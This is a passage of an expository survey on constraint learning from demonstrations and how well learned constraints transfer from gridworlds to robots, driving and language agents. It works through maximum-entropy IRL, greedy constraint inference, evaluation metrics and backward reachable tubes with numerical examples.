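# How well constraint learning transfers from gridworlds to robots, driving and language agents

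## What constraint learning is and what counts as transfer

Constraint learning is a branch of machine learning that infers rules from behaviour. Its methods use recordings of a person or a trained program doing a task well to work out which states or actions that demonstrator treats as forbidden or undesirable. Suppose a driver goes to the same station every morning and never crosses a certain solid line, although crossing it would save two minutes. An observer who knows that the driver wants to arrive quickly can infer from the unused shortcut that some rule forbids crossing the line. The driver also never uses the farm tracks on the far side of town, but those lead away from the station, so the observer can't tell whether they are forbidden.

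Engineers want such methods because many rules are hard to write down. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of human drivers, who choose their speed and their gap to the next car according to traffic, weather and social norms. Most early results come from simple simulators and from gridworlds, where a program moves one step at a time on a board of squares. How much of that success transfers to robots, driving and language models depends a good deal on what counts as transfer.

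Constraint learning grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function that a demonstrator seems to maximise. Kalman posed a version of the IRL problem for control systems in 1964, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) brought it into reinforcement learning. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) added a probability model of an imperfect demonstrator and fitted it to GPS traces of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) used the same model, but took the reward as given and searched for the constraints that made the demonstrations most likely. The search needed a finite list of states and actions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik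 and colleagues, 2021) replaced this search with a neural network, so the method could handle simulated robots whose state takes more than a hundred numbers to describe.

### The constrained decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent (the program or robot that acts) is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of the possible next states, which depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

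A constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Anwar and colleagues take from a 1999 book by Altman, adds a second score, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a threshold $\epsilon$ for it. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

The goal is to collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost at or below the threshold. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

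If costs are never negative and $\epsilon$ is zero, the constraint is hard, and the policy may never do anything that has a cost. A positive $\epsilon$ makes the constraint soft. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a soft constraint permits visits to even very high-cost states if they are rare enough to keep the average cost within $\epsilon$. The distinction is less clear in practice. Anwar and colleagues aim to learn hard constraints, but they train with a small positive $\epsilon$ because their network never outputs a cost of exactly zero, so no policy could satisfy the constraint if $\epsilon$ were zero.

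Constraint learning runs this problem backwards. The observer has the demonstrations, the reward and usually a simulator, and has to recover $c$.

### From inferring rewards to inferring rules

IRL is the older inverse problem of finding $r$ from behaviour, without the constraint. Its basic difficulty is that too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it by preferring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

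Ziebart and colleagues took a different way out. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average behaviour, they chose the one that commits itself to nothing further, which is the distribution of maximum entropy. When the dynamics are deterministic, it gives each trajectory $\tau$ (a whole sequence of states and actions) the probability

$$P(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\beta R(\tau)},$$

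where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter $\beta$, which Scobee and Sastry write out explicitly, sets how good the demonstrator is: at zero the actions are random, and as it grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. Better paths are exponentially more likely, but worse ones remain possible, so one clumsy demonstration does not break the model.

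The driver example shows how to infer a rule from this formula. Suppose the shortcut and the detour are the only two routes, the shortcut earns 10, the detour earns 9, and $\beta$ is 1. The model then assigns a probability of about 73% to the shortcut and 27% to the detour each morning, so ten detours in a row have a probability of about two in a million. If the observer adds a constraint that forbids the shortcut, the detour is the only route left in the sum $Z$, and the same ten mornings have a probability of one. Scobee and Sastry use this logic to rank candidate constraints. The best constraint excludes the paths with the highest total probability, among those the demonstrator could have taken, without excluding any path the demonstrator actually took. A single demonstration that breaks a rule therefore prevents their method from learning that rule.

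Choosing constraints by likelihood alone favours forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do, so most methods add a preference for few or small constraints. With that preference, the farm tracks stay open, because a driver going to the station was so unlikely to use them that banning them would make the observed route almost no more likely.

When states are continuous, it is impossible to list all the trajectories, so methods approximate the calculation with a training loop. In Anwar and colleagues' version, a network gives each state-action pair a number near 1 if it seems allowed and near 0 if it seems forbidden, and the learned cost is one minus that number. The loop alternates between training a policy to maximise the known reward under the current learned cost and comparing that policy's trajectories with the demonstrations. After each comparison, it adjusts the network to give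 higher numbers to what the demonstrator did and lower numbers to what the policy did. Liu, Xu and colleagues illustrate the process on a gridworld. The first policy heads straight for the goal, and because the demonstrator did not, the loop marks part of the straight path as forbidden. The next policy tries the next-best path, and the loop repeats until the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

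That stopping rule tests whether the policy behaves like the demonstrator in the source environment, where learning took place. Quite different cost functions can pass this test, and the survey shows three different forbidden regions that all explain the same demonstrations. A new task or robot may well lead to places that neither the demonstrator nor any of the trained policies visited, where the network's output is extrapolation.

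### The known-reward assumption

The observer in the driving example knew the destination. Without that knowledge, the observer couldn't tell whether the driver wanted to arrive quickly but was following a rule about the line, or simply liked the longer road, since both would lead to the same behaviour. Because many pairs of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, most constraint-learning methods assume that the reward is known and infer only the constraint.

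Anwar and colleagues defend the assumption that the reward is known by saying that most reward functions describe a task to do and certain things to avoid, and that the task is usually easy to write down. This is clearly true for a simulated robot rewarded for each metre it travels, but it is harder to believe of people. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) says the assumption is often unrealistic, because human drivers have different routes and driving styles, neither of which the observer sees directly.

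Their alternative starts from demonstrations that share constraints but pursue different, unknown rewards. They summarise each demonstrated policy by its average features, such as speed or distance to other cars, and treat any mixture of the safe demonstrations as safe. This removes the need for a known reward, but it forbids everything outside the mixtures, which can be far too cautious when demonstrations are few. The cost functions also have to be linear in features that somebody supplies. Jang and colleagues, in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), learn one overall reward and split it into a part for the task and a remainder for the constraint, which they re-use on other tasks. They pick the task-relevant features by hand to make the split. Both methods therefore still need knowledge from the designer, in the form of features instead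 of a reward. Scobee and Sastry mention that the reward could also be learned with ordinary IRL from behaviour recorded before the constraint existed, if such recordings are available.

None of these has displaced the assumption that the reward is known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) includes it in the problem definition. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), Zhang, Chou and Chiu use a known reward for their main results and list it as one of the method's limitations.

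Even when the reward is known, an observer may be unable to tell a constraint from a penalty until the environment changes. In the earlier example, the driver takes a detour worth 9 over a shortcut worth 10. A ban on the shortcut would explain this, and so would a penalty of 1.5 that lowers the shortcut's value to 8.5. If roadworks then reduce the detour's value to 8, a driver under the ban still takes the detour, but a driver under the penalty takes the shortcut. Liu, Xu and colleagues use an example of this form to argue that learned constraints and learned penalties generalise differently even when they fit the data equally well.

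### Two metrics, and what each misses

Researchers usually evaluate a learned constraint by training a policy under it and observing the policy's behavior. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues uses two measures. The violation rate is the share of episodes (runs from start to finish) in which the policy breaks the true constraint at least once. The feasible reward is the reward the policy collects in an episode before its first violation.

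Violation rate and feasible reward can each mislead. Three hypothetical robots earn reward by covering ground in a warehouse with one forbidden aisle. The first stands still, so it violates nothing and earns nothing. The second earns 80 and never enters the aisle. The third earns 100 and then drives into the aisle, in every episode. The first two are equally good by violation rate, and the third has the highest feasible reward because it earns its 100 before entering the aisle.

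In real results too, a method that violates the constraint less can do worse on the task. On a simulated walking robot in the benchmark, one method never broke the constraint and collected a feasible reward of 28.4, while another broke it in 19% of runs and collected 127. Which is preferable depends on how bad a violation is, which neither the reward nor the violation rate measures. In one of the mazes that Zhang and colleagues built, an imitation method spent only 0.1% of its time steps in the forbidden area, but it reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points. Two other methods in the same maze earned more reward than a planner that knew the true constraint, but they did so by spending a fifth or more of their time in the forbidden area.

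Papers also differ in how violations are counted. In the benchmark, the violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation, while Anwar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the share of time steps. A policy that breaks the rule exactly once in every thousand-step episode has a violation rate of 100% by the first measure and 0.1% by the second, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

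Both metrics evaluate a policy, and a policy can score well under a wrong constraint if it never goes where the constraint is wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore also evaluate the constraint itself in their mazes. They divide the area where the learned and true forbidden regions overlap by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for their main baseline, an earlier method. For every method, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden, so the overlap score reflects where a method places the region more than whether it gets the size right. The overlap score is still more relevant than the policy metrics for anyone who wants to reuse a constraint elsewhere.

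All of these measures need the true constraint, which has affected what data the field uses. Liu and colleagues explain that they could not use real-world recordings as demonstrations in their benchmark because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey. Instead, they wrote the constraints themselves and trained programs to obey them. Their highway environment takes its roads and surrounding traffic from recordings of real cars, but the demonstrator is one of these programs, obeying a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum gap of 20 metres.

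### Four moves called transfer

Papers in this area use "transfer" for at least four different moves, which put different parts of the method under strain.

1. To a new task. The rule and the dynamics stay the same and the reward changes. Lindner and colleagues give the example of learning from cars that turn left and cars that turn right, and then applying the inferred rules to a car that has to go straight on.
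2. To new dynamics or a new body. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and imposed it on the same robot with two legs disabled, and on a much simpler robot that also had a different task. A limit on position means the same thing for any body. A limit on following distance does not, if the new vehicle has worse brakes.
3. From simulation to hardware. The dynamics change here too, but nobody has a full description of the change, and the sensors are noisier as well. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.
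4. From synthetic demonstrators to people. The environment may stay exactly as it was. What changes is the source of the data: people pursue rewards that nobody wrote down, break their own rules now and then, and may not fit the maximum-entropy model.

A study can make one of these moves without the others. A study in which a robot arm obeys a constraint learned from a program in simulation has made the third move but not the fourth. A study that fits a model to recorded human driving may have made the fourth without controlling a vehicle.

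"Transfer" can also mean either scaling an algorithm or re-using a learned constraint. In scaling, a research team takes a method that worked on gridworlds, collects new demonstrations in a harder domain, and trains again from scratch. If that succeeds, the algorithm has scaled, but no learned constraint has been transferred. In re-use, the team freezes the cost function learned in the source environment and trains a new policy under it in the target environment, without new demonstrations. The benchmark's results concern scaling, since each method learned a new constraint in every environment. The robot experiments of Anwar and colleagues include re-use, and their two baseline methods show that a method can do well on the original robot but learn a constraint that transfers poorly. One baseline had matched Anwar and colleagues' own method on the original robot. Yet under the constraints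 transferred from both baselines, the new robots committed no violations and earned less reward than a robot trained with no constraint, which Anwar and colleagues attribute to constraints that forbade too much.

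## Gridworld experiments and the assumptions they satisfy

Learned constraints that forbid too much had already appeared in the small gridworlds where the field began, before anyone transferred constraints between robots. Their cause can be traced in a gridworld because the whole calculation fits in a table. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, which many later methods extend or approximate, is the one to start with.

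### The greedy algorithm

Scobee and Sastry begin with what they call a nominal model: a complete table of states, actions and outcomes, with a reward but no constraints. They also need a list of candidate constraints. Each candidate forbids one thing, which can be a single state, a single action wherever the agent might take it, or a feature such as the colour of a cell. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

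1. Use the maximum-entropy formula to predict how the demonstrator would behave under the current model.
2. For every candidate, compute the share $q$ of predicted trajectories that would run into it at least once.
3. Discard the candidates that any demonstration ran into, and pick the one with the largest $q$ from the rest.
4. Measure how much closer the predictions would come to the demonstrations with this constraint in place. If the improvement exceeds a threshold, add the constraint and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

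A ban removes a share $q$ of the sum $Z$ and leaves the rest of the formula alone, so each demonstration becomes more probable by a factor of $1/(1-q)$. The largest $q$ therefore gives the largest gain, which for $N$ demonstrations is

$$\frac{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid\text{with the ban})}{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid\text{without it})}=\left(\frac{1}{1-q}\right)^{N}.$$

Adding one constraint at a time avoids searching through every combination of constraints, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Scobee and Sastry prove that two constraints chosen this way rule out at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would rule out, and that the figure stays above 63% for any number of constraints. But this guarantee concerns likelihood, and a constraint can raise the likelihood without being true.

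Only the stopping rule keeps such constraints out. It uses the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions and is zero when they agree. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to the likelihood, which depends on the number of demonstrations even when each is equally probable. With natural logarithms, a new ban lowers the divergence by $-\ln(1-q)$, so a threshold on this decrease is equivalent to a threshold on $q$. At their preferred setting of 0.1, the algorithm bans anything that no demonstrator used and that appears in more than about 9.5% of the current model's trajectories.

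### Three routes

Suppose people can walk to a goal by three routes. The middle route has length 2, the left and right routes have length 4, and the reward is minus the length. With $\beta$ at 1, the model gives the middle route a probability of about 0.79 and each side route about 0.11. If none of ten demonstrations uses the middle route, they are about 5.2 million times more likely if that route is banned than if it is allowed.

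If some walkers went left and others right, the algorithm stops there, because the demonstrations have used both remaining routes. If all ten went left, it continues. With the middle closed, the model predicts that half of the walkers will go right, so a ban on the right route makes the demonstrations another $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely, even though that route is allowed.

The threshold of 0.1 does not prevent this mistake. The ban on the middle route lowers the divergence by 1.55 and the ban on the right route lowers it by 0.69, so the algorithm accepts both. A threshold between those two numbers would have given the correct answer, but nobody could choose it without already knowing the constraint.

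The figure of 0.69 would be the same if only one person had walked left, but more demonstrations make the coincidence rarer. If walkers pick a side at random, two of them agree half the time, and ten of them agree one time in 512. An allowed state that is just frequent enough to pass a threshold $d$ goes unvisited in $N$ demonstrations with probability $e^{-dN}$. At a threshold of 0.1, that probability is 37% for ten demonstrations and about 1 in 22,000 for a hundred. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raises the probability for a hundred demonstrations to 37%. The chance that at least one such state goes unvisited can be higher, because a grid has dozens of candidates.

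The calculation also treats the demonstrations as independent. If one person goes left on ten walks out of habit, it counts each walk as separate evidence that going right is forbidden, because the model includes no other explanation for the pattern.

The problem gets worse when there are many more places than demonstrations. If the two side routes were replaced with 1,000 equally good ones and ten people took ten different routes, banning the 990 unused routes would make the data $10^{20}$ times more likely, although every one of them is allowed. The greedy algorithm is less prone to this error because it considers one route at a time, and each route is expected in only 0.1% of trajectories. A candidate that covered hundreds of routes at once would easily pass the threshold. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) therefore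 advises using candidate regions of equal size, because a larger region can account for more of the demonstrator's odd behaviour whether or not it is forbidden.

Stocking and colleagues also show how to turn "never visited" into a probability of "forbidden". If there is at most one constraint, and $P(C)$ is the probability that an observer gave it beforehand, then after $N$ demonstrations that avoid it Bayes' rule gives

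$$P(C\mid\text{never visited})=\frac{P(C)}{P(C)+(1-q)^{N}\,(1-P(C))}.$$

The published formula has a minus sign in the denominator where Bayes' rule requires a plus. With a prior of 1%, ten demonstrations that avoid the middle route raise the probability that it is banned above 99.99%. For a state that only 1% of trajectories would visit without a ban, ten demonstrations that avoid it raise the probability from 1% to 1.1%, a hundred raise it to 2.7%, and it takes about 460 to pass 50%. In a large state space, trajectories would visit most states this rarely or even less often.

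### The 9-by-9 grid and the people on the floor

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with moves in eight directions. The agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner and earned more for shorter paths. Some cells were marked green or blue, and the true constraints included a feature, actions and states. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm first picked a feature constraint, then an action constraint. By the sixth pick it had also added state constraints, and its picks agreed with the true constraints.

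The algorithm did not find all the true constraints. One that it missed forbade the diagonal move up and to the left, which leads away from the goal. The algorithm left this move open for the same reason that the farm tracks stay open in the driving example. The omission does no harm for an agent with the same task. But if someone reused the learned constraints for a task whose goal was in the top-left corner, the forbidden move would be the obvious one to make, and the learned constraints would not prevent it.

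They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten independent draws for each setting. The false positive rate, meaning the share of selected constraints that were not real, was higher with lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the data almost perfectly even though the false positive rate was high. The $e^{-dN}$ calculation predicts this pattern. Fit to the data is therefore an unreliable test of whether the constraints are real, since the best fit came with some of the highest false positive rates.

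The same paper also tests the algorithm on human rather than synthetic demonstrators. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and Scobee and Sastry mapped their paths onto cells one foot square. They learned the reward from earlier walks across the same space without the obstacle. At the threshold of 0.1, the algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the blocked cells, but ruling those out made visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three empty cells.

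Scobee (2020) looks more closely at those three cells in his dissertation, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With these cells banned, the model predicted the walkers' paths better than it did with the true obstacle, because the false bans shifted the predicted paths towards the left of the obstacle. Scobee concludes that the algorithm was maximising likelihood as intended and that some "unmodeled bias" may have influenced the walkers. This is the three-route example with real people, who seem to have favoured one side for a reason that was not in the model, and the algorithm represented that preference as a ban. With more walkers, some might have stepped on the three cells and so ruled out the bans. A better search for the maximum would not have helped, because the false constraints fit the data better than the true obstacle did.

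### What later tabular work changed

Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only if every action has one certain outcome. On a slippery floor, a formula for whole trajectories can treat a lucky slip as the demonstrator's choice. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, fix this with causal entropy, which makes each choice depend only on what has already happened. They also redefine the constraint, since a walker beside a ditch might fall in despite trying to avoid it. Their version limits the probability of entering a forbidden state at the next step, and the algorithm sets that limit as low as the demonstrations allow.

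The test was another gridworld with 100 simulated demonstrations. Each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the seven other directions, and the risk limit was 25% for every state. Walking past a forbidden cell was acceptable because the chance of slipping into it was only about 1.4%. Because the limit was fixed in advance, the experiment did not test how well the method learns a demonstrator's tolerance for risk. The first five constraints the algorithm picked were real, but the sixth was not. Some true constraints lay outside the area the demonstrators had covered, and the algorithm instead chose a cell on the edge of that area. The gains in likelihood had already dropped off after the fourth pick, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the sixth might well have excluded the fifth too.

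Stocking and colleagues took a first step beyond gridworlds by simulating a pendulum whose angle and speed vary continuously. They divided the range of both into cells and used a physics solver to work out which cell each push would lead to. They also recorded every candidate region the pendulum crossed on the way, so that it could not skip over a constraint between time steps. The true constraint was one of 100 candidates. After nine demonstrations, it ranked among the five most likely, both with 100 cells and with 1,600. The 100-cell version predicted the pendulum's final position badly, so a rough prediction of which regions the pendulum will pass through is apparently enough to rank the constraints. This is encouraging for anyone whose model of a robot is imperfect.

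Their second test modeled a person standing up from a chair as a pendulum that can also change length, with four numbers describing its state. The true region no longer lined up with the candidate cells, but after five demonstrations the two most likely candidates still overlapped it well. The computation used 2,500 states and took about five minutes on one processor core. The approach cannot scale much further, because a simulated robot whose state takes a hundred numbers would need about $10^{30}$ states even with only two cells per number.

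*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) replaced the ban with a penalty. Its method learned how large a penalty each state, action or colour seemed to carry for the demonstrator, on top of the known reward, and converted large penalties into a probability that something is forbidden. A demonstrator can incur a penalty and continue, so one violation no longer rules a constraint out. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, the method had fewer false positives than theirs when demonstrations were few, and about as many when they were plentiful. It also worked on randomly generated grids where 10% of actions failed. Glazier and colleagues argue that a penalty on a colour could carry over to any other grid with the same colours, but their experiments only test how well the method recovers constraints on the grid where it learned them.

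All of these methods return a single answer. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead infers a posterior, a probability distribution over possible sets of constraints given the demonstrations. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) is a later version that works from an expert's preferences between demonstrations. Its program repeatedly picks a feature at random and either switches it between forbidden and allowed or adjusts its penalty. After each change, it recomputes the likelihood and compares it with the previous value to decide whether to keep the change. In a sampler of this kind, the share of the time that a feature is marked as forbidden approximates the probability that it is forbidden.

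The posterior is useful for cells that nobody had a reason to visit. Marking such a cell as forbidden barely changes the likelihood, so its probability of being forbidden stays near the prior, and a user can see that the data are inconclusive. The greedy algorithm would leave the cell off its list, as if it had found the cell to be safe. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose using the posterior to choose which demonstrations to request next and to train policies that are cautious where the constraint is uncertain. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues write in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that people prefer to know how much confidence to place in an inferred constraint before they use it. However, the posterior depends on the model. If the model doesn't include a habit of walking on the left, the posterior can assign a high probability to a constraint that doesn't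 exist.

Newer algorithms can still fail to recover the true constraint in a gridworld. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes simulated robots, a highway and a 7-by-7 grid with four different maps of forbidden cells. They used the grid to test whether four training-loop methods, given the correct reward, recover the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations. Three of the methods learned policies that matched the demonstrator's well, but the maps they recovered differed significantly from the true ones and in most settings forbade too many cells. Two of those three methods include a term that penalises large constraints, but it had little effect.

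### What a gridworld supplies for free

These experiments rely on conditions that a researcher gets simply by building the grid. Few of them survive intact elsewhere.

| Condition | Robots | Driving | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | Holds in a simulator, only roughly on hardware | Good for the car itself, poor for how other drivers react | Fails when people or other software respond |
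| Known reward | Often holds, because an engineer sets the task | Fails: drivers trade off speed, comfort and effort privately | Mostly fails: few texts come with a score for what the writer wanted |
| Finite list of candidates that includes the true constraint | Workable when a few numbers describe the state | Fails when the rule depends on traffic or weather | Fails: a rule can be any sentence |
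| Near-optimal demonstrators | Holds for trained programs, less well for people | Doubtful, given habits and violations | Doubtful: writers differ in skill and in purpose |
| Full observation | Weakened by noisy sensors | Recordings of traffic leave out what the driver saw and intended | The text leaves out most of the writer's situation |
| A true constraint to check against | Holds if the experimenter sets it | Fails for recorded human driving | Holds only for rules that an experimenter wrote |

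Robots satisfy the most of these assumptions, at least in simulation, and language agents satisfy the fewest. Failures of different assumptions also tend to produce the same error, a false constraint. The greedy algorithm can explain a difference between predicted and actual behaviour only by adding a constraint, so it may add a false one if the model is wrong about how a car brakes, what a driver wants or which side people like to walk on. Methods that learn a penalty can likewise learn a false penalty.

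A mistake of this kind is easy to find on a grid. Scobee and Sastry could call three of their cells spurious because they knew where the obstacle was. Recordings of ordinary traffic come with no such map, and measuring fit alone would not reveal the mistake, because the three false cells improved the fit.

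## What theory says a learned constraint can carry over

A method that makes none of these mistakes can still learn a different rule from the one the demonstrator had in mind. For example, careful drivers following the rule "do not hit the tree" never hit it, but they also never get within two metres of it while heading straight for it at 50 km/h, because neither steering nor braking could then prevent a crash. Recordings of safe driving contain neither kind of state, so an observer cannot tell which of them the rule forbids.

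In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that constraint learning in this situation recovers what control engineers call the backward reachable tube. The tube contains the states from which the robot cannot avoid failure if disturbances such as wind are as unfavourable as possible. Control engineers distinguish it from the failure set, which contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as being in contact with the tree. The failure set depends only on where the tree stands, but the tube also depends on the robot's dynamics, so a car with worn brakes has a larger one. The learned constraint is therefore specific to the demonstrator's dynamics.

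### Why safe demonstrations lead to the tube

The argument begins with a lemma about planning, which states that the best policy is the same whether the planner must avoid the failure set or the tube. A policy that never fails cannot have entered the tube, because failure would have followed, and a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which lies inside it. The two prohibitions therefore allow exactly the same policies, so no number of safe demonstrations can show which one the demonstrator was following.

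Qadri and colleagues then follow one round of the training loop under ideal conditions:

1. The loop starts without a constraint and trains a policy on the known reward plus a bonus for randomness, as in the maximum-entropy model. This policy visits every state with some probability, including the states in the tube.
2. The demonstrator maximises the same reward and bonus while obeying the true constraint. It visits every state outside the tube with some probability and never enters the tube.
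3. A classifier learns to separate the policy's states from the demonstrator's. Its best possible score for a state $s$ is $\hat c(s)=\log\big(\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)/\rho_{\text{dem}}(s)\big)$, where each $\rho$ measures how often the policy or the demonstrator visits $s$.
4. Inside the tube the demonstrator's $\rho$ is zero, so the score is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite. The states with an infinite score count as forbidden, and they are exactly the tube.

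Step 2 relies on the least realistic assumption, that demonstrators visit every safe state. They would sometimes have to take absurd detours to do so, and Qadri and colleagues concede that this is hard to guarantee. Demonstrations of many different tasks help because together they cover more of the safe region. The proof also needs a perfect solver, unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function of the state. With fewer demonstrations, the learned constraint also forbids safe states that no demonstrator visited, as it did in the gridworlds. Constraint learning therefore recovers the tube only in the best case, and in practice the learned constraint will contain errors.

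### Weak brakes and strong brakes

For example, a constraint might be transferred between two cars with different brakes. A car driving straight at a wall at speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a$, needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 10 m/s, that is 10 m if the car can brake at 5 m/s² and 5 m if it can brake at 10 m/s². Both cars have the same failure set, contact with the wall, but the unavoidable zone in front of the wall is twice as deep for the car with weaker brakes.

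The constraint learned from the weak-braked car is too cautious for the strong-braked one and can make its task impossible. At 10 m/s, the strong-braked car must start braking 10 m from the wall, although it can stop in 5 m. At 5 m from the wall, it may drive at no more than 7.1 m/s, although 10 m/s would be safe. If its task starts 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, no policy satisfies the constraint, even though the car could stop with 3 m to spare.

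Transfer in the opposite direction, from the strong-braked car to the weak-braked one, is safe only if the planner uses the weak-braked car's dynamics to look ahead. The learned constraint permits 10 m/s at 6 m from the wall, but from there the weak-braked car hits the wall at 6.3 m/s even under full braking. On the way, it enters the region that the constraint forbids, because it is still doing 8.9 m/s at 4 m. The planner therefore has to rule out the state at 6 m as well. The same calculation rules out every distance below 10 m at 10 m/s, which matches the weak-braked car's own tube at that speed. A monitor that compared only the car's current state with the learned constraint would give no warning until 4 m, when the crash was already certain.

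This direction works because the lemma's argument holds for any forbidden region that contains the failure set and lies inside the new robot's own tube. The strong-braked car's tube meets both conditions for the weak-braked car, but the weak-braked car's tube does not meet both for the strong-braked car. Qadri and colleagues agree that nothing is lost when the constraint comes from a robot so agile that its tube equals the failure set. They add that a constraint from a moderately agile robot makes a non-agile one over-cautious, but this does not follow from their premises. They assume that the moderately agile robot's tube lies inside the non-agile robot's tube, so every policy that keeps the non-agile robot safe also keeps it out of the smaller tube.

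Real robots cannot always be ranked by agility. One van may brake well but steer badly while another does the reverse, so each can avoid failure from some states where the other cannot. Neither van's tube then contains the other's, and a constraint learned from either van can be too cautious for the other.

### Why agile simulated systems hide the difference

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle with a position and a heading. The car had to get from a start to a goal without touching a round obstacle of radius 1, while a disturbance pushed it by up to 0.6 along each axis. The car moved forward at 0.6 by default. The agile version could change that speed by up to 1.5 either way, and the non-agile version by up to 0.7. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could therefore back away at 0.9, slightly faster than the worst disturbance could push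 it (about 0.85), while the non-agile car could back away at only 0.1.

For each version of the car, Qadri and colleagues trained demonstrators that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and ran a constraint-learning method that combines many tasks. They also computed the true tubes numerically on a grid of eight million cells. For the non-agile car, both the tube and the learned constraint were visibly larger than the obstacle. For the agile car, both were close to the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrators rarely covered. The evidence that the learned constraints match the tubes is mainly visual, since the caption to the accuracy scores describes a comparison with the obstacle instead of the tube. Still, the same obstacle led to different learned constraints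 for the two cars, as the theorem predicts.

The result also shows why the problem went unnoticed. In an ordinary gridworld without slipping, an agent next to a forbidden cell can simply step elsewhere, so the tube and the failure set are the same except around dead ends, and a constraint learned there looks like the rule itself. Success in such an environment doesn't show whether the constraint would still hold with different brakes, because the demonstrator never needed to brake.

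### Storing the rule as a penalty

Transfer also depends on the form in which a method stores what it has learned. Constraint-learning methods usually produce a cost function, which a planner then uses as a constraint. A simpler option is a reward correction, which adds a learned penalty to the known reward and then trains an unconstrained policy. Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about whether a reward correction transfers as well as a constraint.

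Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the usual formulation, which nests three searches:

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\big].$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $J(\pi,f)$ is the average total of $f$ that a policy $\pi$ collects. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of cost relative to reward, and training raises it until the policy obeys the constraint.

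Hugessen and colleagues prove that the search over $\lambda$ is unnecessary if the class of cost functions is closed under positive scaling, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of its members. The class then includes $\lambda c$, so a search over $c$ alone covers every combination of the two. The shorter search cannot do better than the longer one either, because it amounts to fixing $\lambda$ at 1. The problem becomes inverse reinforcement learning for the reward $r-c$, with $r$ known. A network whose output lies between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues used, does not meet the condition, because it cannot output five times a cost of 1. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use an output without an upper limit, and on simulated robots their version did about as well as a standard three-level method or better. They conclude that learning a constraint this way involves no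 loss of transferability.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They point to the same weakness that made a penalty less reliable than a ban in the station example, where the shortcut was worth 1 more than the detour. A correction of −2 keeps the policy on the detour, but not if the shortcut's advantage grows to 5, whereas a ban would block the shortcut however large its advantage.

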